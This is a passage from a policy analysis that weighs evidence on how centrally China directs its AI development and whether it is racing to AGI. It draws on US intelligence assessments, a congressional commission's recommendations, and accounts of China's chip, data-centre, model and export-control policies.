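| Coordination | "Whole-of-government approach" and "state direction of the private sector", for technology in general | Government funding is one of China's advantages; nothing on who directs the work |
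| Speed | A "boom in generative AI", with many new models | China is driving adoption "at scale", at home and abroad |
| Aim | To be the most influential AI power by 2030 | To be the global AI leader by 2030 |
| Capability | Chinese firms already lead in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance | The strongest rival to a United States that leads in AI innovation |

Between the two editions, the agencies may have changed their minds about Chinese coordination, or they may have softened the language because relations had improved. The 2026 text notes that Beijing was prioritising a stable economic relationship after the two presidents met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. In the same document, the agencies wrote that talk of "adversary alignment" among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea "overstates the depth of cooperation" between them, but they gave no similar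 warning about Chinese AI.

The Cipher Brief, a security news site, reported that the 2026 assessment describes a coordinated, national-level Chinese strategy to displace the United States in AI by 2030. The 2026 pages on AI and on China contain no such description. It closely resembles a sentence in the 2025 edition, but there the agencies wrote "multifaceted", which does not imply "coordinated". If busy people in Washington rely on summaries like this one, they may be more confident of Chinese coordination than the intelligence justifies.

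ODNI's 2025 assessment also reports that Beijing sees American measures against China as part of a "concerted, whole-of-government effort" at containment. Both governments could be that coordinated, but American officials know from the inside how untidy their own can be. In December 2025, for example, the think tank FDD (2025) found an "apparent dissonance" in American policy. An official report on China's military had noted its reliance on American AI chips but did not mention the administration's recent decision to sell high-end Nvidia chips to Beijing.

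These documents are better evidence of the official position than of what officials privately think. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, told the House Intelligence Committee that her briefing gave the agencies' assessments and not her personal views (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*).

### Two presidents and two races

There is some evidence of what Biden officials privately believed. Transformer reported that key officials grew concerned about AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The ideas then popular in policy circles were that AGI would come soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain a lasting advantage. Reporters who had interviewed President Biden's senior officials on background wrote in January 2025 that every conversation "came back to China". Officials speaking anonymously have less reason to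 exaggerate their views for the public, although background briefings are also a good way to win support for a policy.

The Trump administration kept the idea of an AI race but changed what counts as winning. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the winner is the country with the largest AI "ecosystem", because it will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. David Sacks, then the president's chief adviser on AI, said that winning meant a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". An official who thinks this way can fear competition from cheap and popular Chinese models without believing that China has a crash programme or any central direction of its AI work.

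The plan is about a race with China, but it contains little about China, and its introduction never names the country. On the web page that summarises the plan, the White House describes the United States as the current world leader in data-centre construction, computing hardware and models. It concedes that China has one advantage, having rapidly expanded its electricity grid while American capacity has stagnated since the 1970s. In a passage of the plan quoted by the trade publication MeriTalk, the White House wrote that the risks in today's American frontier models are probably a preview of what adversaries will have "in the near future", so it expects China to follow closely behind.

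Two of the plan's instructions suggest that the White House wants to know more about its rivals. The Defense Department and ODNI are to keep comparing how far American, competing and hostile national security establishments have adopted AI. The intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and others are to collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security. The plan is good evidence that the White House believes it is in a competition, but it does little to show that the White House believes in a Chinese master plan.

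Sometimes the belief served to justify a decision officials had already made. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his new term, the day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks then said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke the order, which Sacks said had held American companies back "without asking whether China would do the same". Sacks may well have believed this, but the revocation can hardly have been a response to R1.

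### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on what trade with China means for national security. The commission can advise Congress but not make policy. Its *2024 Report to Congress*, sent on 19 November 2024, made 32 recommendations and marked ten as the most important. The first of those ten recommended that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 members of the commission voted to approve the report.

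The full recommendation has two specific measures and is in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the technology chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's report.

The first is broad multiyear contracting authority, and enough money to use it, so that the executive branch could hire leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress usually approves federal spending a year at a time. A multiyear contract would give a company deciding whether to build an enormous data centre more assurance that its customer will still be paying in the fourth year.

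The second is a "DX" rating for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". DX is the top grade for government orders under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, and manufacturers must fill DX orders before lower-rated and commercial ones. If the rating covered chips and electrical equipment, the AGI programme could obtain them ahead of almost everyone else.

The recommendation would answer three of the six questions for judging coordination by giving Washington control over the goal, much of the funding and the allocation of scarce equipment. It does not settle who would direct the researchers, who could release or sell the result, or who could stop the work. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He added that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme had also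 been contracts with industry. The Manhattan Project did rely on industrial contractors, but they could not sell the product to anyone else.

#### The evidence that China was racing

The commission had plenty of evidence that the Chinese state cares about AI. Its chapter recounts that Chinese commentators called AlphaGo's victory over China's top Go player in May 2017 a "Sputnik moment", two months before the State Council published its AI strategy. By one estimate, state-led investment in Chinese chips had exceeded $150 billion since 2014, including provincial money. Government departments had set a target of raising the country's computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025. The chapter also describes tighter political control, including a new Communist Party commission that took over decisions on science and technology in 2023.

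The same chapter contains much evidence that China's programme is not run smoothly. About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models in June 2024. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, complained that "too many" large language models were wasting resources, particularly computing power. China's guidance funds mix public and private money to steer investment into favoured industries, but researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American think tank, found that most "fail to live up to their ambitions", partly because of bureaucracy and incompetent management.

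The commission judged that the United States led in most of what AI needs. Engineers and industry insiders had told The New York Times that Chinese companies were at least a year behind in generative AI, and Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, put the gap at two years or more. The commission also cited a study that found China was struggling to spread AI through its universities and industries. This seems at odds with the intelligence agencies' 2026 claim that China was driving adoption at scale, although China could have improved in the meantime.

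The chapter gives no evidence that China was racing to AGI. It describes Beijing's plans for leadership, self-reliance, military uses of AI and its spread through the economy, all of which a government can pursue without an AGI programme. The premier's "AI+" initiative of 2024, for instance, was meant to bring digital technology into traditional industries.

#### The criticism and the defence

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, nonetheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI systems to armed forces. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published the same day as the report, the journalist Lovely objected that nothing in the report supported Helberg's claim. Its few mentions of AGI were all in the recommendations. Lovely asked why the commission would leave out solid evidence if it had any,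 but did not rule out that China was seeking AGI.

Lovely also found technical mistakes. The commission referred to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and described OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". Its definition of AGI is worse because it sets two different thresholds, possibly years apart. It covers systems "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains, then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Congress could not tell from this definition when the programme had succeeded. The errors suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI had checked the top recommendation closely, though they don't show that the commissioners were wrong about China.

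One possible answer to Lovely is that the evidence was secret. The commission received classified briefings and puts some of what it learns into a classified annex, so the public report may omit evidence the commission had. But Kuiken's own defence suggests otherwise. Kuiken told Axios about urging the other commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time with how advanced it was and how fast it was moving, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. This was an argument for acting without evidence, because the evidence might come too late.

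Kuiken argues from prudence, as General Groves did when he was unwilling to rule out a German bomb, and his argument doesn't require a false belief about China. Helberg stated his claim as fact. A unanimous vote can hide this difference, and newspaper readers saw only Helberg's version. When Axios raised the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks but said most people would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government. Axios quotes neither Kuiken nor the vice chair, Randall Schriver, on the chance that an American crash programme would frighten Beijing into starting one.

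Schriver's main worry was that the United States would be "asleep at the switch as China surged ahead". Both commissioners spoke two weeks after DeepSeek released R1. Schriver called the timing of the release "really quite helpful" because the administration was considering tighter export controls. But Congress can learn little from a good Chinese model about whether Beijing directed the work or wants AGI.

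#### What became of it

In February 2025 the commissioners were still presenting the report to lawmakers and officials, while Congress was mostly busy with a budget bill. The White House then chose an approach far from a state crash programme. It wrote in its July plan that the federal government should create conditions in which "private-sector-led innovation can flourish", and that developers should decide for themselves whether to release their models openly. The plan also includes an order to gather intelligence on foreign frontier projects, which addresses Kuiken's fear of surprise far more cheaply than a crash programme would.

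### What AI companies told Washington

Companies that stood to gain from an AI race did much to spread the idea of one. A 2026 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell traces how these companies used the idea. Transformer, which Hashim edits, published an account by one of the co-authors.

Warnings about Chinese AI began as arguments against regulation. In 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, after a scandal over the misuse of its users' data. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would "fall behind Chinese competitors". In 2024, when California was considering a bill to make companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

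Some warnings about China came from companies that wanted government contracts or looser rules. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. That comparison depends heavily on whether it includes company money, because private firms pay for most American AI. Scale won a $249 million deal with the Pentagon in 2022. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules on training data.

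Anthropic and Nvidia have drawn opposite conclusions from the AI race with China, and each recommends what suits its business. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tighter export controls on chips so that China does not build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America calls it an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

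But a claim that benefits the person making it can still be true. Zuckerberg's description of Chinese technology companies as a real competitive threat has held up rather well, since they now build the closest rivals to the American frontier models. There is much less evidence for Sam Altman's 2017 story of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". Both men stood to gain from what they said, so a motive is a reason to check a claim but not proof that it is false.

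The study's account of motives also doesn't fully explain what officials believe. Transformer's article accepts that some people who talk of a race are sincere and have legitimate concerns. Jason Matheny, one of the people behind the 2022 chip controls, had studied risks to human survival at Oxford and had no commercial interest in chips. Krishnan came to the White House from Andreessen Horowitz, yet he rejects the idea that AGI is near. Some funding also goes to both sides of the argument. Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder, also paid for work at CSET and RAND, two of the think tanks that appear to have shaped Biden's policy.

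### Overrated or underrated?

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has written with a colleague that officials in Washington constantly ask them who is winning the race. This is better evidence of what officials believe than a speech, because an official who asks a specialist presumably wants to know the answer. Sheehan thinks the question rests on a mistake, because the Communist Party is asking what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years, much as it did six years ago. He told Transformer that the greatest risk in the story of a race to AGI is that policymakers will work from an increasingly unrealistic picture of China.

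Officials who distrust China's public plans can reply that a published plan for factories and hospitals doesn't rule out a secret project. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec pointed out to The Cipher Brief that China has models it does not release, and that companies such as Alibaba and Tencent operate under heavy government oversight. He concluded that the real gap between the countries could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

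People who think Washington underrates China can point to examples such as HarmonyOS, the phone operating system made by the telecoms company Huawei. In May 2019 the United States cut Huawei off from the licensed version of Android, which its phones had used. American technology publications feared the ban would do Huawei irreparable harm, and Western critics dismissed HarmonyOS, its replacement for Android, as little more than a copy of Android's open code. Five years later HarmonyOS was running on more than 900 million devices, according to the commission. The analyst Dan Wang, whom the commission also cites, argues that outsiders often miss Chinese innovation because so much of it is in unglamorous manufacturing.

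Most of these examples concern capability, and an official could accept all of them while doubting that anyone in Beijing directs the whole programme. Huawei is harder to reconcile with that doubt, because the commission credits its recovery partly to state support and privileged access to the Chinese market. Critics who dismissed the company may have underestimated the state as well as the engineers.

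Some in Washington also hold a cruder belief in Chinese coordination, which they extend to American politics. In the spring of 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared at the Capitol with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI regulation. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded advocacy group American Edge Project, said Chinese propaganda was making "a co-ordinated push" to turn Americans against data centres, and that lawmakers like Sanders were falling for it. China may well run such propaganda, but Americans can object to a data centre near their homes without being influenced by it.

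Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, responded that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any country except the United States set the global standard. At about the same time, The Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

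## How centrally China's AI development is run

The Chinese government runs some parts of the country's AI programme very tightly and leaves others mostly to companies. It has a secret crash project to build the machines that make advanced chips. But it did not plan DeepSeek, whose R1 model put China close to the American frontier in early 2025 and seems to have surprised Chinese leaders about as much as American ones. The "whole-of-government approach" that American intelligence agencies described in 2025 fits the chip project well, but not DeepSeek.

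### How a national plan becomes local projects

The State Council's AI plans contain goals and dates but few orders. Ministries turn the goals into funding programmes, standards and rules. Provinces and cities write their own plans, and companies decide how much of this to follow. *Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments* (2025) describes the central government as giving a "stamp of approval", while local governments and a favoured "national team" of private companies, such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, do the work.

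On 8 July 2017, the State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, with the goal of leading the world by 2030. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) lists two related plans the council issued in 2015, Made in China 2025 for manufacturing and Internet+ for services.

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how the plan was carried out. The Ministry of Science and Technology took the lead, set up advisory committees and directed money to research. Chinese governments were already investing in companies through venture capital funds, creating an average of 238 a year between 2013 and 2018, and the plan directed these funds towards AI. Private investors clustered on the coast, so the state funds also brought AI money to inland areas that had little of it.

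Provinces and cities then competed to become the national centre for AI, building research parks and offering subsidies to attract companies and talent. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent also invested heavily, partly to match the government's priorities and partly for their own reasons. China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017, ahead of the American share of 38 per cent. The plan can't explain all of that rise, because it came out in the second half of 2017.

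The plan moved a lot of people and money, but not towards the technology that turned out to matter most. In 2017, Chinese leaders thought of AI as a set of applications, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation. Chinese companies did come to dominate the world market for facial recognition. But when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it became obvious that American companies were ahead in a kind of AI that the Chinese planners had hardly considered.

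AI Plus, the initiative to spread AI throughout the economy, began as little more than a slogan. In July 2025, more than a year after the premier launched it, Singer and Sheehan still called it a "policy meme" because it had no plan of action and gave no ministry a defined job. Local governments acted without waiting for such a plan. Liaoning, a north-eastern province, announced that it would have an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) by 2027, combining Shenyang's heavy industry with Dalian's technology companies.

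In August 2025 the State Council called for AI penetration across industries to reach 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, with "ubiquitous deployment" by 2035, according to the blog post *Beijing Just Dropped a Five-Year Plan, and AI Got Top Billing* (2026). The same post quotes Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the German think tank MERICS, who regards these figures as "signals rather than actual targets". That seems right, because "penetration" could cover both a factory run by robots and a factory with a chatbot on its website, and an ambitious mayor has an incentive to count both.

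Signals can still be powerful. After R1 came out, state-owned companies and local governments rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models, although many were deep in debt. Hospitals used them to help plan treatment, and officials to help find missing people. A similar rush followed the 2017 plan. American officials who think Chinese plans change behaviour therefore have good evidence.

The results that companies and provinces report are less trustworthy. *Forecasting financial distress* uses Chinese companies' AI adoption to help predict financial trouble, and it warns that its measures probably capture strategic responses to policy as well as real use. A company that advertises its AI because Beijing favours the technology will look to observers in Washington as if it is following a national programme. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of work on national control of AI, finds that studies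 of China identify the intended coordination mechanisms, but that more research is needed on how universities, firms and public services carry them out.

### Rival ministries and changes of direction

The ministries in Beijing also compete with each other. The Ministry of Science and Technology led AI policy until about 2020. The Cyberspace Administration, which originally managed internet content, then took over, and from late 2022 the National Development and Reform Commission challenged it. Even the order in which ministries sign a major regulation matters, because it affects their budgets and their officials' careers. When seven agencies signed the 2023 rules on generative AI, the commission signed second, after the Cyberspace Administration.

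The policy changed along with the ministry in charge. Singer and Sheehan think the party loosens control when it feels technologically behind and tightens it when it feels strong. Between 2020 and 2022, when it felt strong, regulators stopped the share sale of the payments company Ant Group at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi right after it listed in the United States. Then ChatGPT appeared while the Chinese economy was doing badly, and the government wanted its technology companies to catch up.

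Companies and scholars had some influence over China's 2023 AI rules. The Cyberspace Administration's April draft required AI developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs, which no developer could do. Scholars published objections, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The July version included many of the changes they wanted.

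These swings are evidence against a master plan. The government spent two years punishing its technology companies and the next two urging them on, so it was not carrying out a fixed programme for 2030. The swings do not show that China's programme lacks central control, because the government was strong enough to cancel an enormous share sale at the last minute.

Singer and Sheehan's pattern is plausible, but they identified it after the fact from only a few policy changes. They also recognised that it supported no clear prediction for 2025, when Chinese AI looked strong but the economy looked weak. Beijing has since added many controls, perhaps because it is confident in Chinese AI, or perhaps because it fears the harm the newest models could do to computer security.

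### How much the state spends

In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, an American Air Force general, estimated that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. Jamieson did not publish a method, and did not say that the money was all for research or all from the government. Others soon treated it as if it were all government research spending. A 2019 article in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, compared the $70 billion with the $4 billion the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research, which made the United States look far outspent.

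CSET, the think tank whose research on investment funds the congressional commission later cited, checked the claim in 2019. It estimated that Chinese governments, national and local, had spent between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion on AI research and development in 2018. Beijing does not publish a figure for AI, so the researchers took the total for each kind of research and multiplied it by a range for AI's share:

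| Kind of research | Total in 2018 | AI's assumed share | AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 64.9 billion yuan | 1–3% | $0.09–0.29 billion |
| Applied research and development | 371.8 billion yuan | 3–10% | $1.6–5.4 billion |
| Defence | up to 185 billion yuan | 1–10% | $0.3–2.7 billion |

CSET estimated the shares from samples. For basic research, it searched the grants of China's main science foundation for terms such as "machine learning" and found 1,268 grants, which made up 3.1 per cent of the money. For applied research, it read the descriptions of 594 projects in a national programme. It counted 22 as AI projects on a strict definition and 85 on a loose one that included robots and "smart" infrastructure. The defence row is mostly guesswork. China does not publish its military research budget, so CSET assumed that part of the government's unexplained science spending was military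 and that the armed forces gave AI roughly the same priority as civilians did.

CSET had little confidence in the exact range but was fairly confident in ruling out spending of tens of billions of dollars a year. The range was close to what the American government planned to spend in 2020, about $1 billion on civilian AI research and $4 billion on military. The Science and Technology Policy Institute, which advises the White House, later identified $138 million of AI research in three of China's more transparent funding programmes, where CSET's method gave $211 million to $452 million. The Institute concluded that nobody could credibly estimate total civilian spending.

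So a frightening number about China was much too high as a measure of public research, and it spread because people forgot what it measured. But the 2018 figures are now old. Bank of America expected AI capital investment in China to reach $84 billion to $98 billion in 2025, and the top of that range would be 48 per cent more than in 2024. Governments would provide $56 billion and internet companies $24 billion, according to Tech Wire Asia. Capital investment mostly means buildings and equipment, so these figures are not comparable with CSET's, but they suggest that the Chinese state now pays for more than half of the country's AI capital investment.

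The whole build-out is still small by American standards. The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* puts the top of the Bank of America range at one-fifth of the annual spending that the consultancy Bain expects in the United States. The security company Recorded Future judged in 2025 that Chinese governments probably spend more on AI than American ones, while private investment is far larger in the United States.

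The money in investment funds is even harder to count. China's guidance funds have secured commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) over two decades, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. But CSET found that by the end of 2018 such funds had raised less than a third of what they had announced, and they usually spend what they raise over several years. It estimated that they put $2 billion to $8 billion into AI-related activity in 2018, and suspected that even this was too high. Their managers had little reason to back risky start-ups, because they would not get rich from a success, so much of the money went to established companies and industrial parks.

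State investors have become much more active since then. They took part in more than 140 AI deals in 2025, compared with about ten a year before 2018, and Beijing has launched a national venture fund of about 1 trillion yuan for young technology companies. These figures come from the news page of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, and are rough at best. Part of the growth makes up for a drop in venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups, which fell by nearly half in the year to early 2025.

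A lot of this public money is outside Beijing's control. Shenzhen, for example, set up its own 10 billion yuan fund for AI and robotics, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*.

### Chips

China does have a Manhattan-style project, but its goal is a machine for making chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which uses light to etch the circuits of the most advanced chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells such machines, and under American pressure the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. The full report is in Daily Sabah's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025).

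Reuters' sources described a project that is centrally coordinated by nearly every measure. The government runs it and sets its deadlines. It is part of a chip strategy led by Ding Xuexiang, a close ally of President Xi Jinping who heads the party's science and technology commission. Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers, and its chief executive briefs senior leaders. Former ASML engineers work in the laboratory under false names, with matching identity cards. Huawei's chip staff often sleep at work and can't go home during the week, and teams don't know what the others are doing.

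People who knew about the work compared it to the Manhattan Project, and here, unlike in most cases, the comparison fits. The work is the clearest example of the new whole-nation system, the party's term for concentrating public and private resources on a national goal. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi called for using that system in AI and singled out advanced chips and basic software as the technologies to master.

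The machine produces EUV light but had not made a working chip when Reuters published its report. The government wants it to do so by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. The hardest part is the optics, because the Chinese team can't get the precision mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but the technology did not produce commercial chips until 2019. China has the advantage of knowing that the technology can work and having old ASML machines to take apart.

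Most of these details come from a few anonymous sources, though Reuters also found patents and recruitment notices that support parts of the story. If the details are right, outsiders had underestimated China. Analysts had expected it to take China about a decade to match the West on chips, and ASML's chief executive had said "many, many years". The project also gives some support to officials who suspect that China does important work outside its published plans, although it became public less than a year after the prototype was finished.

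The rest of the chip industry is less unified. Beijing wants chipmakers to use Chinese equipment, but they also have to produce chips this year, so they still buy large numbers of ASML's older machines. China provided roughly 16 per cent of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026, according to a Reuters report on Euronext.

### Data centres

Local governments have built many unneeded data centres. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that, according to Chinese media, up to 80 per cent of the country's new computing capacity was idle. Many owners had expected AI companies to rent it for training models, but lacked the right equipment and customers. Xi complained about the duplication at a party conference on cities that July, asking whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

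This is good evidence against tight coordination, because it comes from the man who would do the coordinating. The planning system also encourages this pattern. Every provincial leader heard the same signal, and building a data centre was a sensible response for each of them.

Beijing has much firmer control over which chips go into data centres. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Two months later Reuters reported that data centres with any state funding would have to use Chinese chips, and that projects less than 30 per cent complete would have to remove foreign ones. Companies generally wanted Nvidia's chips because they were better and came with familiar software. Making companies give up chips they preferred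 for a national goal is a stronger sign of coordination than offering a subsidy they would gladly have taken.

Beijing has told Alibaba what it can't buy, but there is no sign that it has pooled the large companies' chips for one national model, as a Manhattan-style project for AGI would probably require.

### Models

Private companies build most of China's leading models, and they compete fiercely. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and no one had considered it a national champion. In May 2024, after DeepSeek had undercut its competitors' prices, Alibaba reduced the price of one model by 97 per cent and Baidu made two of its models free on the same day. A central planner might want cheap AI, but would be unlikely to have a dozen companies lose money on nearly the same product to get it.

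Most of these companies also publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that anyone can run or adapt them. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, says that China has "opted to go all in" on this approach. By March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Beijing supports open models, but companies with little money for marketing have their own reasons to release them for free. Much as Jervis would have expected, Luong's use of "China" makes many separate business decisions look like a single national one.

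State control over model companies grew once they succeeded. In 2025 officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, were reportedly screening investors before allowing them to meet the company's managers, and had told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some employees had handed in their passports. In May 2026 Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel abroad. By September the requirement covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), which relays a later Bloomberg report.

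China had long limited foreign travel by sensitive researchers and the heads of state-owned companies, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* notes. Extending these limits to private companies was new, as were two sets of published rules. The first, in force since July 2026, restricts companies' ability to send technical staff abroad. The second, in force since 15 September, lets the authorities stop anyone who endangers China's "industrial or technological security" from leaving the country. The second is very vague, and Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore said in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders would learn what it meant only from cases.

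Beijing also made Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI company. These are serious powers over private companies, but an engineer who can't travel abroad may still be free to work on anything in China. The reports describe officials keeping people and technology in the country, but none describes them assigning DeepSeek's researchers to a task.

#### Export controls on models

The newest restrictions concern the models themselves. In July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI (the international name of Zhipu AI) about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of technologies whose export would require a licence or be banned. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the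 draft added 23 AI technologies. The ministries took public comments until 15 November.

The draft is narrower than the July report suggested. It would ban exports of AI that generates malicious software and restrict exports of AI that helps to find security flaws. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists models trained on sensitive state data and AI agents that serve national defence among the banned exports. But foreigners could still use even a restricted model through an app, a website or a connection from their own software. Companies could publish models openly with an almost automatic licence, and the rules would not apply to anything already public. The commerce ministry's spokesperson described these exemptions in an interview with the state news agency Xinhua, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), and said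 that the controls were not aimed at any country.

One part, a registration requirement, took effect at once. Under the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a company must register before it sells any of the listed technologies abroad, licenses them for foreign use or passes into foreign ownership, and must name the recipient, country, purpose and expected price. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another model developer, had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to a state-media account cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Beijing therefore knows more about what its AI companies send abroad and can refuse some of it, but it has let the companies continue the business they had chosen.

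These controls are not proof of a Chinese master plan, since the US government, under a very different system, had also become worried about AI models' hacking abilities. In early June 2026 the US Commerce Department put controls on Anthropic's latest models because of those abilities, and later removed them. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) describes the Chinese proposal as mirroring that move.

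### The six questions, layer by layer

The table applies the six questions to the four civilian layers. In the third row, "scarce equipment" means computing power or the parts and tools needed to make chips.

| Question | Advanced chip-making machines | Data centres | Leading models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | Beijing | Beijing in outline; local governments and companies choose the projects | Mostly the companies | Beijing in outline; local governments and companies choose the uses |
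| Who pays? | Mainly the state | Governments and internet companies | Mostly private companies, with some state investors | Companies, local governments and state-owned firms |
| Who controls the scarce equipment? | The state and Huawei | The owners, though Beijing limits foreign chips | The companies, within the same limits | The users and their suppliers |
| Who directs the staff? | The state and Huawei | The owners | The companies, though the state can keep key people in China | The employers |
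| Who decides on publication and sale? | The state | The owners | The companies, subject to approval at home and new export rules | The companies, subject to content rules |
| Who can stop the work? | Beijing | Beijing | Beijing | Beijing |

Central coordination is high for advanced chip-making machines, moderate for data centres and low for model development. Applications are somewhere in the middle, because Beijing has persuaded nearly everyone to use AI but has not decided what most of them use it for.

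Central control is hardest to judge in the military use of AI. China's armed forces answer to the party through a single commission, so formally the centre decides almost everything. But there is little public evidence of how they choose, buy or share AI systems, and CSET had to guess even how much they spent on them. Services under a single chain of command can still have different plans, as the American services' rival forecasts during the missile gap showed.

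The bottom row of the table is the same in every column because Beijing can stop almost anything. It has used this power often enough that everyone takes it seriously, which probably explains much of the American belief in Chinese coordination. There is little evidence that Beijing chose what DeepSeek and its rivals are building, but someone who sees it halt a share sale, block a takeover and keep engineers in the country can easily assume that it did.

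American officials who describe China's whole AI programme as centrally directed therefore overestimate how much the state coordinates work on frontier models, the part that worries them most. They were more wrong in 2024 than they are now. Beijing already controls where the leading researchers can travel, which chips their employers can buy and who can own the companies, so it would need fewer new powers than it did two years ago to choose their research as well.

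## Whether China is racing to AGI, and how fast it moves

Several Chinese AI companies are openly trying to build AGI, but China's leaders have not declared it a national goal. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, and the gap grew in the autumn of 2026.

China's aims matter a great deal in American arguments about AI safety. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Thompson (2026) describes often hearing that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but that it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. Thompson adds that people who make this argument often begin by admitting they are not experts on China.

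### What the leadership wants

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the race to AGI is between American companies, based on what Beijing has done and what its advisers believe. They report in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent, and see today's models as a promising step towards it but probably not enough to reach it. After Zhipu and DeepSeek released models that matched Western ones in 2024, the government pushed harder for adoption through AI Plus instead of starting a crash programme. A resolution on reform that Xi and other Politburo members drafted that year led to a law promising private companies stronger rights.

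China's shortage of computing power supports their conclusion. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. A government determined to reach AGI first with so few chips would probably gather them in one place, but Beijing has left them with competing companies.

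But the shortage may be the only reason Beijing favours diffusion, in which case it might pursue AGI as soon as it had the chips. American Affairs argues instead that the Chinese state may have made a sincere judgement about where AI's long-run benefits will come from. The timing supports this view, since Chinese plans already emphasised applications in 2017, five years before the United States imposed broad controls on AI chips. However, those plans predate ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of what the leadership would do today with unlimited chips.

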